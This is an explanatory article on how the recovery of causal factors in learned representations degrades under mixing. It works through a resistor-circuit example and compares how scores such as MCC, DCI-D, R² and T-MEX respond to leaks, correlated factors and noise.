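# How the recovery of causal factors degrades when learned variables mix them

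## What does it mean to recover the true factors, and what counts as mixing?

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that turns raw data, such as pixels or sensor readings, into a list of numbers that is easier to use. Much of this work assumes that a few underlying variables produced the data, and that a good representation would give each of them its own number. Photographs of a ball, for example, would have one number for position, one for size and one for colour. Researchers call such a representation disentangled, though no single formal definition has won wide acceptance, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) note in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Identifiability theory, which comes from statistics and signal processing, is the study of when data can guarantee that a model finds the underlying variables. Without such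 a guarantee, a common result is mixing, where one learned number responds to several underlying variables at once.

### From factors to units

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) illustrates this with a small physical system. Current flows through a resistor while an ammeter, a voltmeter, a thermometer and a thermal camera take readings. Four quantities underlie these readings: the ambient temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V.

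In the standard picture, the true factors z take some values, and a generating map g turns them into observations x = g(z). Here, g is the physics of the circuit plus the instruments. A learner has access only to x, and it trains an encoder f that turns x into learned units f(x).

Whether the true factors z are recovered depends on the composed map h = f∘g, where g generates the data from the factors and f encodes the data into learned units. Neither map is enough to judge recovery on its own. The generating map may mix the factors badly and the encoder may still separate them perfectly, while even a very simple encoder that copies the sensor readings keeps every mixture they contain. Researchers can inspect h in a synthetic experiment because they chose z, but they can't do so with real data, which is why theorems about h are useful.

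The circuit's four quantities can't all vary freely, because two laws tie them together. The first is R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)), where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀ and α sets how fast resistance rises with temperature. The second is Ohm's law, V = IR. Once T and I are fixed, these laws determine R and V. Joshi and colleagues say that the circuit has an effective dimensionality of two. Two such circuits, A and B, on the same bench give an example with four factors that can vary freely, namely the temperature and current of each circuit (T_A, I_A, T_B, I_B).

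### Three kinds of recovery

We can write h as a 4×4 grid whose rows are the learned units and whose columns are T_A, I_A, T_B and I_B, in that order. An entry is a star if the unit responds when that factor changes and the other three stay fixed, and a zero otherwise.

$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0&*&0\\ *&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&*\\ 0&*&0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{permutation}}
\qquad
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0&*&*\\ 0&0&*&*\\ *&*&0&0\\ *&*&0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{block}}
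\qquad
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}*&*&*&*\\ *&*&*&*\\ *&*&*&*\\ *&*&*&*\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{linear}}
$$

In permutation recovery, every row and every column has exactly one star. Unit j is an invertible function of a single factor, ψ_j(z_π(j)), where π is an unknown reordering. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) defines disentanglement this way. The definition leaves the order, scale and sign of the units undetermined. For example, a model can double a factor and halve its effect in the generating map without changing the data. The functions can also be nonlinear, so a pair of units that output tanh T and ∛I meets the definition.

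In block recovery, the factors fall into groups, and each group of units is an invertible function of exactly one group of factors, with any amount of mixing inside the group. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement weaker but often more realistic. In the grid above, units 1 and 2 encode circuit B and units 3 and 4 encode circuit A, but no unit encodes a temperature or a current alone. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) writes the linear version as P₁BP₂, where B is block-diagonal and P₁ and P₂ reorder its rows and columns, so one may have to sort them before the blocks are visible.

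Linear recovery means that the units equal Az + b, where z is the vector of true factors, A is some invertible matrix and b is some constant shift. None of A's entries has to be zero, so every unit may mix all the factors, but someone who knew A could undo the mixing exactly.

These definitions don't quite form a ranking from strong to weak. For example, the unit tanh T satisfies permutation recovery but fails linear recovery. Block recovery allows extreme nonlinear distortion within circuit A, as long as circuit B is kept out of it. Linear recovery rules out that distortion but lets the two circuits mix freely.

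An identifiability theorem limits which h remain possible. It shows that all models in some class that match the data distribution exactly recover the same factors up to a stated ambiguity, such as reordering and rescaling. A claim of identifiability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ambiguity. For example, a representation can satisfy a theorem about linear recovery and still have no unit that is meaningful by itself. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) stress in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that identifiability is a property of the model class, not of any training method. It presumes that the data distribution is known exactly, so a finite training run can miss the factors for reasons the theorem does not cover.

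### How much mixing, and relative to what

Mixing means that a row has more than one star. Trained encoders rarely produce exact zeros, so the size of the unwanted entries matters. The leak coefficient ε is the weight of an unwanted factor when the intended factor has weight 1. Factors can have different units, such as degrees and amperes, so they must be put on a common scale before their weights can be compared, usually by dividing each factor by its typical variation.

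Suppose the resistor is copper, whose resistance rises by about 0.4 per cent per degree, and that the temperature typically varies by 10 degrees and the current by 20 per cent. A typical change in current then changes the voltage by 20 per cent, and a typical change in temperature changes it by 4 per cent. A learned unit that copies the voltmeter reading is therefore roughly current plus 0.2 times temperature, which makes it a current unit with ε = 0.2.

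Whether a unit counts as mixed always depends on which list of factors somebody chose. The voltmeter measures voltage, which is a good physical quantity. If the list of true factors had been (T, V) instead of (T, I), the same unit would be pure, and a unit for current would be mixed. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task, and that inspecting the representation cannot settle it. Moran and Aragam make the related point that a unique answer need not be meaningful. Principal components, the directions along which data vary most, are well defined but often have no clear interpretation.

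### Why mixing is the default

Take one circuit, and let T and I be independent and Gaussian (each follows the bell curve), with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(T,I)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(T^2+I^2)/2}.$$

It depends only on T² + I², the squared distance from the centre, so the cloud of points is perfectly round. Now turn the axes by an angle θ:

$$u = T\cos\theta + I\sin\theta,\qquad v = -T\sin\theta + I\cos\theta.$$

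Because u² + v² = T² + I², the pair (u, v) has the same density as (T, I), so u and v are also independent and Gaussian. A model that treats u and v as the factors and reverses the rotation inside its generating map assigns every set of sensor readings the same probability as the correct model does, so more data cannot distinguish the two. At 45 degrees, each unit mixes temperature and current equally, and the leak coefficient, which equals tan θ here, is 1.

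Hyvärinen and colleagues add a counting argument for linear generating maps. Gaussian data are fully described by their means and covariances. With four factors and four sensors, the map has 16 unknown weights, but a 4×4 covariance matrix has only 10 distinct entries. The six missing numbers are the angles of a rotation in four dimensions.

In this sense, mixing is the default. Only quarter turns give separated units, but every other angle θ fits the data equally well, so a training procedure that doesn't favour any angle will practically always learn a mixture. Real procedures do favour some angles, but because of the architecture, the penalty terms and the optimiser, not the fit to the data. The variational autoencoder, a popular network that learns an encoder and a generating map together, has this problem by design because it usually assumes round Gaussian factors. Moran and Aragam point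 out that understanding the model requires identifiability while generation does not, so mixing doesn't matter to someone who only wants realistic images.

### The nonlinear case

Requiring non-Gaussian factors helps when the generating map is linear, but the problem returns in a worse form when the map is curved. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit the key construction, from 1952, to the mathematician Georges Darmois. In the circuit example, the first learned factor is the voltmeter reading, which blends current and temperature. The second is the percentile rank of the thermometer reading among all moments with the same voltage. This percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every voltage, so it is independent of voltage. The two numbers together still determine T and I, but each is a mixture of them. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, call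 it absurd that, going by independence alone, any observed variable could count as a true component.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) generalized this in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showing that there are always infinitely many solutions if the generating map is unrestricted. Machine-learning researchers took up the point about twenty years later, through *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018). Its theorem shows that for any two or more independent factors that have a density, infinitely many invertible maps from the factor space to itself make every output depend on every input almost everywhere, yet leave the distribution unchanged. This applies to uniform factors as well as to isotropic Gaussians, which are the easy case. A method that uses only x therefore cannot distinguish the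 separated factors from fully mixed versions of them.

In the same work, Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, running six methods at six regularisation strengths with 50 random seeds on each of seven data sets. Seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and there was apparently no way to identify the good runs without labels for the true factors. However, the theorem is about arbitrary generative models, and the researchers note that real data may have structure a method can exploit if its built-in assumptions match that structure.

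### What restores recovery

Most later theory consists of finding such structure, usually by assuming that the factors or the map have some property that a rotation, or its nonlinear equivalent, would destroy.

- **Non-Gaussian factors.** For linear maps, Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that if mixtures of independent non-Gaussian factors are themselves independent, the mixing matrix has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column, which is the permutation pattern. (Uniform factors fill a square, and a tilted square gives itself away: when u is at its extreme, v has no room to move.)
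- **Several environments.** If someone records the circuit under different known conditions that change how each factor varies, a false solution has to survive every change at once, and Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner show that with enough variety it cannot.
- **Interventions.** An experimenter who resets one factor at a time, leaving the mechanisms behind the others alone, reveals which changes belong together; Moran and Aragam review proofs that this can recover single factors even through a nonlinear map.
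- **Time.** Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, recover each factor up to a transformation of its own when the factors' statistics drift over time.
- **Sparsity.** If each sensor responds to only a few factors, as a thermometer does, a rotated solution needs more connections than the true one, and *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves permutation recovery from conditions of this kind alone.

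The environments need not be labelled. Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, models the factors as a mixture of Gaussians and the generating map as piecewise linear. Two Gaussians are generically enough to rule out any linear change of coordinates that maps the whole mixture onto itself, and further conditions on the map take the place of the labels. To recover individual factors, Wu also assumes that the factors are independent within each Gaussian.

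### Correlation, mixing and loss

Three different things can make a representation look untidy, and they call for different responses. For one circuit:

| True factors | Learned units | Factors correlated? | Units mixed? | Factor lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a thermostat links T and I | T, I | yes | no | no |
| T and I independent | T + I, T − I | no | yes | no |
| T and I independent | T | no | no | yes |
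| T and I independent | T + I | no | yes | yes |

Factor correlation, ρ, is a property of the world and does not appear in h. If a thermostat makes current and temperature rise and fall together, a perfect encoder has correlated units because the factors themselves are correlated. Its temperature unit will help predict the current, but this is not mixing, because changing I while holding T fixed leaves the unit unchanged. In the second row, the units are uncorrelated but thoroughly mixed. The presence or absence of correlation between learned units is therefore poor evidence of whether they are mixed, and correlation also distorts some of the usual scores.

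Confusing correlation with mixing can lead to a training penalty that creates the mixing it was meant to prevent. Suppose ρ = 0.8 and the penalty forces the units to be uncorrelated. The pair (T, I) violates this constraint, but the pair (T, I − 0.8T) satisfies it, with a leak coefficient of −0.8. Several of the methods that Locatello and colleagues tested use penalties of this general type.

Loss shows up in the grid as a column of zeros, or more subtly as units that together no longer determine all the factors. Mixing without loss is reversible in principle (for example, half the sum of T + I and T − I is T), but a lost factor cannot be recovered. Whether an omission counts as loss again depends on what was free to vary. An encoder that outputs only (T, I) loses nothing by leaving out resistance and voltage, because they could not vary independently of T and I.

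Splitting a factor across units is easy to mistake for mixing. An encoder with spare units may spread a single factor T over two of them, say as sin T and cos T. The factor's column then has two stars, but neither unit is mixed, because each row still has only one.

### What "breakdown point" means here

In robust statistics, the standard definition of the breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far off. Research on learned factors has no generally accepted equivalent, so a breakdown point there is meaningful only when stated with the kind of recovery that fails, the quantity that was increased, and the level at which the failure occurred.

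Strict permutation recovery and linear recovery can give very different answers for the same two units, such as T + εI and I + εT. Strict permutation recovery fails for any nonzero ε, while linear recovery holds until ε reaches 1, where both units become T + I and one direction is lost. If the second unit is I − εT instead, linear recovery holds for every ε.

Published results differ in the same way. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) reports an experimental failure, in which recovery became unreliable after an earlier theorem's sparsity assumption was violated for a random subset of up to half the factors. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, instead prove a threshold for when the assumption that separate parts of an observation are independent given the factors is violated. Their exact guarantee, that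 the factors as a group can be separated from the noise, holds while the violation stays below a limit set by the gaps in a certain spectrum, a set of numbers much like the eigenvalues of a matrix. Above that limit, an error bound replaces the guarantee. Recovery may well still succeed there, because the condition is sufficient and nobody has shown that it is necessary.

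## How do matching and the usual scores respond as mixing grows?

Researchers who test an identifiability theorem usually generate data from factors they chose, train an encoder on the data, and report a single score for how well the learned units match the factors. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis published at major venues between 2020 and 2025. They found that 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), 9 on R², and 2 on DCI, the family of scores that includes DCI-D. The choice matters because the same mixture can score 0.89 on one of them, 0.28 on another, and 1 on the third.

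### One leak, and many small ones

To compute MCC, take the correlation between every factor and every unit, drop the signs, and look for the one-to-one pairing with the largest total. MCC is the average correlation in that pairing:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{d}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\bigl|\text{corr}(z_i,u_{\pi(i)})\bigr|$$

Here u₁ to u_d are the learned units, and π runs over all pairings of these units with the d factors. Standard assignment algorithms find the best pairing without trying every one. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces this use of the score to Hyvärinen and Morioka's 2016 work on time series.

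Suppose a unit should track z₂ but also picks up some of z₃, so that u = z₂ + εz₃, and suppose the two factors are independent with variance 1. The covariance of u with z₂ is then 1 and the variance of u is 1 + ε², so

$$\text{corr}(z_2,u)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}.$$

The score is 0.995 at ε = 0.1, 0.894 at ε = 0.5 and 0.707 at ε = 1. For the voltmeter unit from the circuit example, which is current plus 0.2 times temperature, it is 0.98.

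Solving the formula for ε gives ε = √(1/r² − 1), the leak that a correlation of r allows. A correlation of 0.99 allows a leak of about 0.14, 0.95 allows 0.33, and 0.9 allows 0.48. The score changes little under a small leak because the correlation with the intended factor drops by only about ε²/2, while the correlation with the unwanted factor grows in proportion to ε. At ε = 0.1, the correlation with the intended factor has dropped by about 0.005, and the correlation with the unwanted factor has risen to about 0.10. The full table of correlations therefore reveals a small leak much earlier than MCC, which leaves out every entry outside the best pairing.

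Small leaks add up. If a unit picks up all d − 1 other factors with the same weight ε, its correlation with the intended factor is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(d-1)\varepsilon^2}}.$$

With ε = 0.1, the correlation is 0.96 for ten factors and 0.707 for 101 factors, the same as for a single leak of 1. The squared correlation is the share of the unit's variance that comes from the intended factor, so it doesn't show how the rest is divided among the other factors. Averaging over factors loses even more information. If eight of ten units are pure and the other two are even blends of two factors, MCC is still 0.94.

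Noise and curvature can lower a correlation even without mixing. If z is Gaussian, the unit z³ depends only on z, but its correlation with z is only 0.77, lower than that of a unit with a leak of 0.5. The usual remedy is to replace the ordinary (Pearson) correlation with Spearman's, which compares ranks and gives 1 for any increasing function. Spearman's still fails for functions that go down and up again. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) illustrates the pairing step with two units that hold the squares of two factors in swapped order, and treats the swapped pairing as a perfect match. The Pearson correlation would be 0.97 for factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, but for factors symmetric around zero, both Pearson's and Spearman's would be 0.

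*ICE-BeeM* also uses MCC on photographs, where the true factors are unknown, to compare the units from 20 training runs with one another. A high score means that the runs agree. Agreement is useful, but it can't establish purity, because an architecture that favours one particular mixture will produce that mixture in every run.

### Rotations

Writing one unit as z₂ + εz₃ doesn't specify the other unit. In a rotation, both units mix by the same amount, with one equal to z₂cosθ + z₃sinθ and the other to z₃cosθ − z₂sinθ. Two of the four correlations between units and factors are then cosθ in size and two are sinθ, so MCC is the larger of the two values. It falls from 1 at 0 degrees to 0.707 at 45 degrees, where the two possible pairings tie and neither unit is more "the z₂ unit" than the other. Past 45 degrees the best pairing switches and the score rises, returning to 1 at 90 degrees, where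 the units are pure but have swapped places.

More factors allow lower scores. For the two circuits, with all four factors scaled to variance 1, consider the units

$$\tfrac12(T_A+I_A+T_B+I_B),\quad \tfrac12(T_A-I_A+T_B-I_B),$$
$$\tfrac12(T_A+I_A-T_B-I_B),\quad \tfrac12(T_A-I_A-T_B+I_B).$$

When a rotation mixes four independent factors evenly, every correlation is ½ in absolute value, all 24 pairings tie, and MCC is 0.5. In general, a rotation that mixes d independent factors evenly scores 1/√d, the lowest MCC any rotation can have. (The squared entries of a rotation matrix add up to 1 in every row and column, so they form a weighted average of pairings. Under those weights, the average pairing score is the sum of the cubed absolute entries divided by d, which is smallest when all entries are equal in absolute value. MCC uses the best pairing, so it can't be below this average.) An MCC of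 0.5 with four factors can therefore come from four units that each mix all four factors equally, so it doesn't show that the encoder recovered half of them.

Some papers apply the best linear map to the units before they compute the score. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) calls this "weak" MCC and the version above "strong" MCC. The 45-degree rotation scores 0.707 on strong MCC and 1 on weak MCC, so an "MCC" without either label in a results table may measure recovery of single factors or recovery up to a linear map.

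*Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of disentanglement scores, argues that a good score should be robust to rotation, since rotating the axes leaves the factors as independent as before. That makes sense for someone who wants linear recovery, but much less for someone who wants to read individual units, because a rotation would mislead them.

### DCI-D and R² on the same example

DCI starts with a probe, a simple model that predicts each factor from all the units together. For each unit i and factor j, the probe yields an importance a_ij, a non-negative number for how much the unit contributes to predicting that factor. Dividing by the row total gives shares p_ij = a_ij / Σ_k a_ik. DCI-D then measures how concentrated each unit's shares are:

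$$D_i = 1+\sum_{j=1}^{d}p_{ij}\log_d p_{ij},\qquad \text{DCI-D}=\sum_i w_i D_i,$$

where w_i is unit i's portion of all the importance. D_i is 1 if the unit helps to predict only one factor, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them.

R² needs no such breakdown. If ẑ_j is the best linear prediction of factor j from all the units, then

$$R^2=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(1-\frac{\text{E}\,(z_j-\hat z_j)^2}{\text{Var}(z_j)}\right).$$

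Suppose two independent factors, z₂ and z₃, are mixed in the units u₁ = z₂ + εz₃ and u₂ = z₃ + εz₂. The probe recovers z₂ exactly as (u₁ − εu₂)/(1 − ε²), so its weights on u₁ and u₂ are in the ratio 1 to −ε. If importance is the squared weight, then at ε = 0.5 the two shares of importance are 0.8 and 0.2, and D_i is 0.28.

| Leak ε | MCC | DCI-D, squared weights | DCI-D, absolute weights | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
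| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

R² measures linear recovery, so without noise it drops only at ε = 1, where the two units coincide. Real encoders are noisy, so R² drops earlier and more gradually. If each unit also carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, R² falls to 0.75 at ε = 0.9, because z₂ − z₃ has shrunk to the size of the noise.

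The two DCI-D columns differ only in how they measure importance. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2023) uses absolute weights for linear probes, while for tree-based probes importance is the reduction in prediction error, which behaves more like squared weights. The score also depends on the base of the logarithm, which is the number of factors. With ten factors instead of two, each unit in the same pair at ε = 0.5 would score 0.78 rather than 0.28. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) reports that results from tree-based probes are highly sensitive to settings such as tree depth, and that some earlier work didn't tune them. These differences make it hard to compare DCI-D values across papers or to convert one into a leak coefficient.

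DCI-D can also score a mixed unit higher than a pure one. Suppose the encoder of the circuit outputs a mixed unit, the voltmeter reading I + 0.2T, and a pure unit, the thermometer reading T. A linear probe predicts the current by subtracting 0.2 times the thermometer reading from the voltmeter reading, and it predicts the temperature from the thermometer reading alone. The voltmeter unit is therefore used to predict only one factor and gets D_i = 1, while the thermometer unit is used to predict both and gets less. Because the probe predicts factors from units, its weights describe how to undo the mixture rather than what each unit contains. The overall score is still below 1, which indicates that some mixing is present.

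*Measuring Disentanglement* tested many scores on a more gradual version of this. It used eight independent factors and 20,000 samples, and each unit was (1 − α) times its own factor plus α times a neighbouring one, giving a leak coefficient of α/(1 − α). As α rose, DCI-D fell roughly linearly. Z-diff, which uses a classifier to predict which factor the experimenter held fixed, was still perfect at α = 0.5, where every unit is an even blend of two factors. Several other scores were zero at that point, so they could not distinguish a blend of two factors from a blend of all eight. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (Julka, Wang and Granitzer, 2024) traces this kind of failure to formulas that use only the gap between the two largest entries.

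(The review describes all the factors as fully recoverable throughout the test. That isn't quite true at α = 0.5. With an even number of factors, the alternating sum z₁ − z₂ + z₃ − … then cancels out of the units completely.)

The scores respond differently to mixing, so it is useful to read them together. Eastwood and colleagues give the example of a code in which every unit mixes all the factors evenly and invertibly. A linear probe predicts the factors perfectly, yet DCI-D is 0. A high R² with a low DCI-D thus suggests mixing without loss. They also prove that a DCI-D of 1, which is not enough on its own, guarantees permutation recovery when there are as many units as factors, prediction is perfect, and the companion score for whether each factor depends on a single unit is also 1. The proof also requires an importance measure that is zero only when the probe doesn't use a unit.

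MCC and R² are on different scales. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to 81 per cent of the variance, so noisy but pure units can have an MCC of 0.9 and an R² of 0.81. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* gives the ordering MCC ≤ R ≤ R², where R is the multiple correlation, but the last inequality should be R² ≤ R, since squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. It is better to match the score to the claim, as *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* does by reporting MCC for the recovery of single factors and R² for the recovery of the factors as a group.

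### Correlated factors raise the score

So far the factors have been independent, but many theorems no longer require this. For example, Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* that single factors with arbitrary dependencies can be recovered from linear mixtures if enough data sets rescale the factors in different ways. Their main application is brain imaging, where activity in different regions is often strongly correlated. But the scores used to test such theorems depend on the correlation between factors as well as on the mixing.

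Let z₂ and z₃ have variance 1 and correlation ρ. The covariance of z₂ with u = z₂ + εz₃ is now 1 + ερ, and the variance of u is 1 + ε² + 2ερ. Joshi and colleagues therefore get

$$r(\rho)=\frac{1+\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}}.$$

At a leak of 0.5, the correlation between a learned variable and its factor is 0.894 when the factors are independent, 0.945 when the correlation between factors (ρ) is 0.5, 0.978 at ρ = 0.8 and 0.989 at ρ = 0.9. The encoder is the same in every case. At ρ = 0.8, a leak of 0.5 scores about as high as the voltmeter's leak of 0.2 did with independent factors.

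Squaring the formula makes the reason easier to see:

$$r^2 = 1-\frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\rho^2)}{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}.$$

The factor 1 − ρ² is the share of z₃'s variance that a linear prediction from z₂ leaves unexplained. As ρ approaches 1 or −1, this share goes to 0, and for any ε below 1 the correlation goes to 1. This happens because z₃ becomes nearly a copy of z₂ (or of its negative), so adding some of it to the unit has almost no effect on the correlation.

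The derivative of r with respect to ρ is

$$\frac{dr}{d\rho}=\frac{\varepsilon^2(\varepsilon+\rho)}{(1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho)^{3/2}},$$

which is negative below ρ = −ε and positive above it. The minimum is therefore at ρ = −ε, where r = √(1 − ε²), or 0.866 for a leak of 0.5. There is something odd about this point. The covariance between the unit and the unwanted factor is ε + ρ, which is zero there. The score is at its lowest exactly where the unit has no correlation with the factor that contaminates it.

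The second unit of the symmetric pair behaves the same way, and matching always selects the correct pairing because (1 + ερ) − (ε + ρ) = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) is never negative. But the margin can become small. At ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, a unit's correlation is 0.98 with its own factor and 0.91 with the other.

A typical linear mixture approaches a perfect MCC at both extremes. Joshi and colleagues state this result for linear mixtures in general, but an exact 45-degree rotation is an exception. Its units are z₂ + z₃ and z₃ − z₂, and as ρ approaches 1, the second becomes a tiny remainder almost unrelated to either factor, so MCC falls from 0.707 to 0.5. Their simulations gave the factors equal pairwise correlations and mixed them with random matrices, using 1,000 samples per run and averaging over five random seeds. The MCC of thoroughly mixed encoders rose as high as 0.97. DCI-D failed in the opposite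 direction. With ten factors, it was close to zero for nearly every mixture, mild or severe, which makes it hard to distinguish a recoverable mixture from no recovery at all. R² held steady, but it doesn't respond to invertible mixing.

Joshi and colleagues varied the severity of the mixture through the condition number κ of the mixing matrix, the ratio between its largest and smallest stretch. They call κ the degree of entanglement and say that κ = 1 returns to pure units, but κ measures how badly noise interferes with undoing the mixture, not how much mixing there is. A rotation has κ = 1 at every angle, including 45 degrees, because it stretches nothing, and setting κ to 1 in their own construction leaves a random rotation. An encoder that outputs T and 50 times I has κ = 50 and no mixing. For the symmetric pair, κ is (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), which goes to infinity as ε approaches 1, where R²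 collapses.

The Amari distance, which Eastwood and colleagues mention alongside MCC as commonly used, is more suitable for linear mixtures. It is zero only for matrices with a single non-zero entry in each row and column. Its usual normalised form divides each entry by the largest in its row, does the same by column, and averages the results, leaving out the largest entries. This gives exactly ε for the symmetric pair and tanθ, which is also the leak coefficient, for a rotation of up to 45 degrees. Unlike MCC, the distance depends only on the mixing matrix, so correlation between factors can't inflate it.

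### Missing factors, spare units and noise

Joshi and colleagues ran three further tests with hand-built encoders, so that any strange result would come from the score and not from training.

In the first, they took ten factors and kept only some of them, each in a perfectly pure unit. MCC was 1 even when nine of the ten factors were missing, because it averaged only over the pairs it could form. R² with independent factors was about equal to the fraction kept, as it should be. The paper contradicts itself on DCI-D, which stays at 1 when factors are missing according to one of its propositions but declines steadily in one of its experiments.

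The likely explanation is how importances are normalised. The proposition assumes that a factor that cannot be predicted has zero importance for every unit and so drops out of the score. Eastwood and colleagues instead make importances sum to 1 for every factor, predictable or not. Under their definition, a single remaining unit gets an importance of 1 for all ten factors, so DCI-D is 0. The two published versions of the score therefore give opposite results for the same encoder.

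Missing factors are harmless if they are redundant. When one factor was the cube of another, R² and DCI-D correctly stayed near 1 after it was dropped. When one factor depended on two others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance, no score reflected that the omission lost no information.

The second test gave the encoder more units than factors, which is the normal situation when nobody knows how many factors there are. Here the scores moved in both directions, with five factors and 1,000 samples:

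- When several units shared each factor without any mixing (say sin T and cos T for temperature), MCC fell from about 0.85 with twice as many units as factors to about 0.65 with ten times as many. Every factor was still recoverable from its own units, but MCC allows only one unit per factor. DCI-D stayed near 1.
- When every unit was a linear blend of the factors, DCI-D rose from about 0.42 with one and a half times as many units as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many, although the units were as mixed as before.

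In the third test, the units were random numbers unrelated to the factors, so a sensible score would be close to 0. MCC was 0.83 when there were half as many units as samples and as many factors as units.

This is a selection effect. With n samples, the correlation between two unrelated variables is rarely exactly zero, and it typically has a size of about 1/√n. MCC then picks the best match for each factor out of m candidates, and the largest of m such chance correlations is roughly

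$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

The figure of 0.83 needs some caution, however. The values Joshi and colleagues list for this formula fit ten units, which would mean 20 samples, and the formula then gives only 0.48. They attribute the difference to the approximation being rough in small samples. That can't be the full explanation, because 20 samples of unrelated variables produce a correlation as large as 0.83 less than once in 100,000 tries. If they computed MCC only on the fifth of the samples they held out for the scores that need a probe, they would have used four samples, which do give about 0.85.

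The number of samples affects the expected noise score far more than the number of units does, because their formula contains only the logarithm of the number of units. The formula therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the ratio of units to samples governs the effect, or their warning against MCC whenever that ratio exceeds about 0.1. With 1,000 units and 2,000 samples, the ratio is again one half, but the expected noise score is only 0.08. With 4,096 units and 400 samples, a realistic case for a language model, it is about 0.2, which is far below 0.83 but high enough to make comparisons between weak scores unreliable. The safest course, which they also recommend, is to score a random encoder with the same numbers of units, factors and samples, and to report the result next to the real one.

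*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) fits the transformation on half the samples and computes MCC on the other half. This removes the advantage of choosing the match that scores best by chance, although random units still score slightly above zero because MCC ignores the signs of the correlations.

R² on held-out data stayed near 0 for random units in every setting, but DCI-D sometimes did not. *Measuring Disentanglement* found that pure noise scored above 0.3 on DCI-D with a lasso probe, a linear regression that pushes most weights to exactly zero. The few weights that stay nonzero by chance look like a one-to-one pattern, and the DCI-D formula doesn't account for whether the probe can predict anything.

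### Testing for leaks directly

MCC can mislead when factors are correlated, because a unit can correlate with a factor it doesn't contain. The definition of mixing suggests holding all the other factors fixed and checking whether the unit still varies with the one in question. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, turn this into a score called T-MEX, for test-based measurement exclusivity.

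The method starts from a grid of stars and zeros that states which units should depend on which factors, for example the permutation or block pattern that a theorem promises. For every unit u_j and factor z_i, it then tests the hypothesis

$$u_j \;\perp\; z_i \;\big|\; \text{all the other factors},$$

which says that u_j is independent of z_i once the other factors are known. If the test rejects this, the observed grid gets a star in that position. T-MEX is the number of positions where the two grids disagree, so 0 is the best value. (Joshi and colleagues plot it on a scale where 1 is best.)

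Even a perfect encoder won't always score 0, because the tests can give false alarms. If each test has a false-alarm rate of α and detects real dependence with probability at least β, a perfect encoder's expected score is at most α times the number of zeros in the expected grid plus (1 − β) times the number of stars. The permutation grid for four factors has 12 zeros, so with α = 0.05 and tests that never miss real dependence, the average score can be as high as 0.6.

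To check the score, Yao and colleagues simulated a system in which a hidden factor Z₁ influences two others, Z₂ and Z₃, and trained an encoder to produce a unit for Z₁ alone. They compared three versions of that unit on 50 data sets of 4,096 samples each. Model A was well trained. Model B had stopped training after 51 steps. For model C, they added 0.2Z₂ − 0.1Z₃ to model A's unit.

| Model | T-MEX | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ |
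|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B, barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| C, deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The R² columns give the share of each factor's variance that the single unit explains. In model A, the unit predicts Z₂ and Z₃ quite well without containing either, because Z₁ influences both. In model C, Z₂ and Z₃ were deliberately leaked into the unit, yet it predicts them less well. R² would therefore wrongly suggest that the unit is purer in model C than in model A. T-MEX found both leaks in all 50 data sets.

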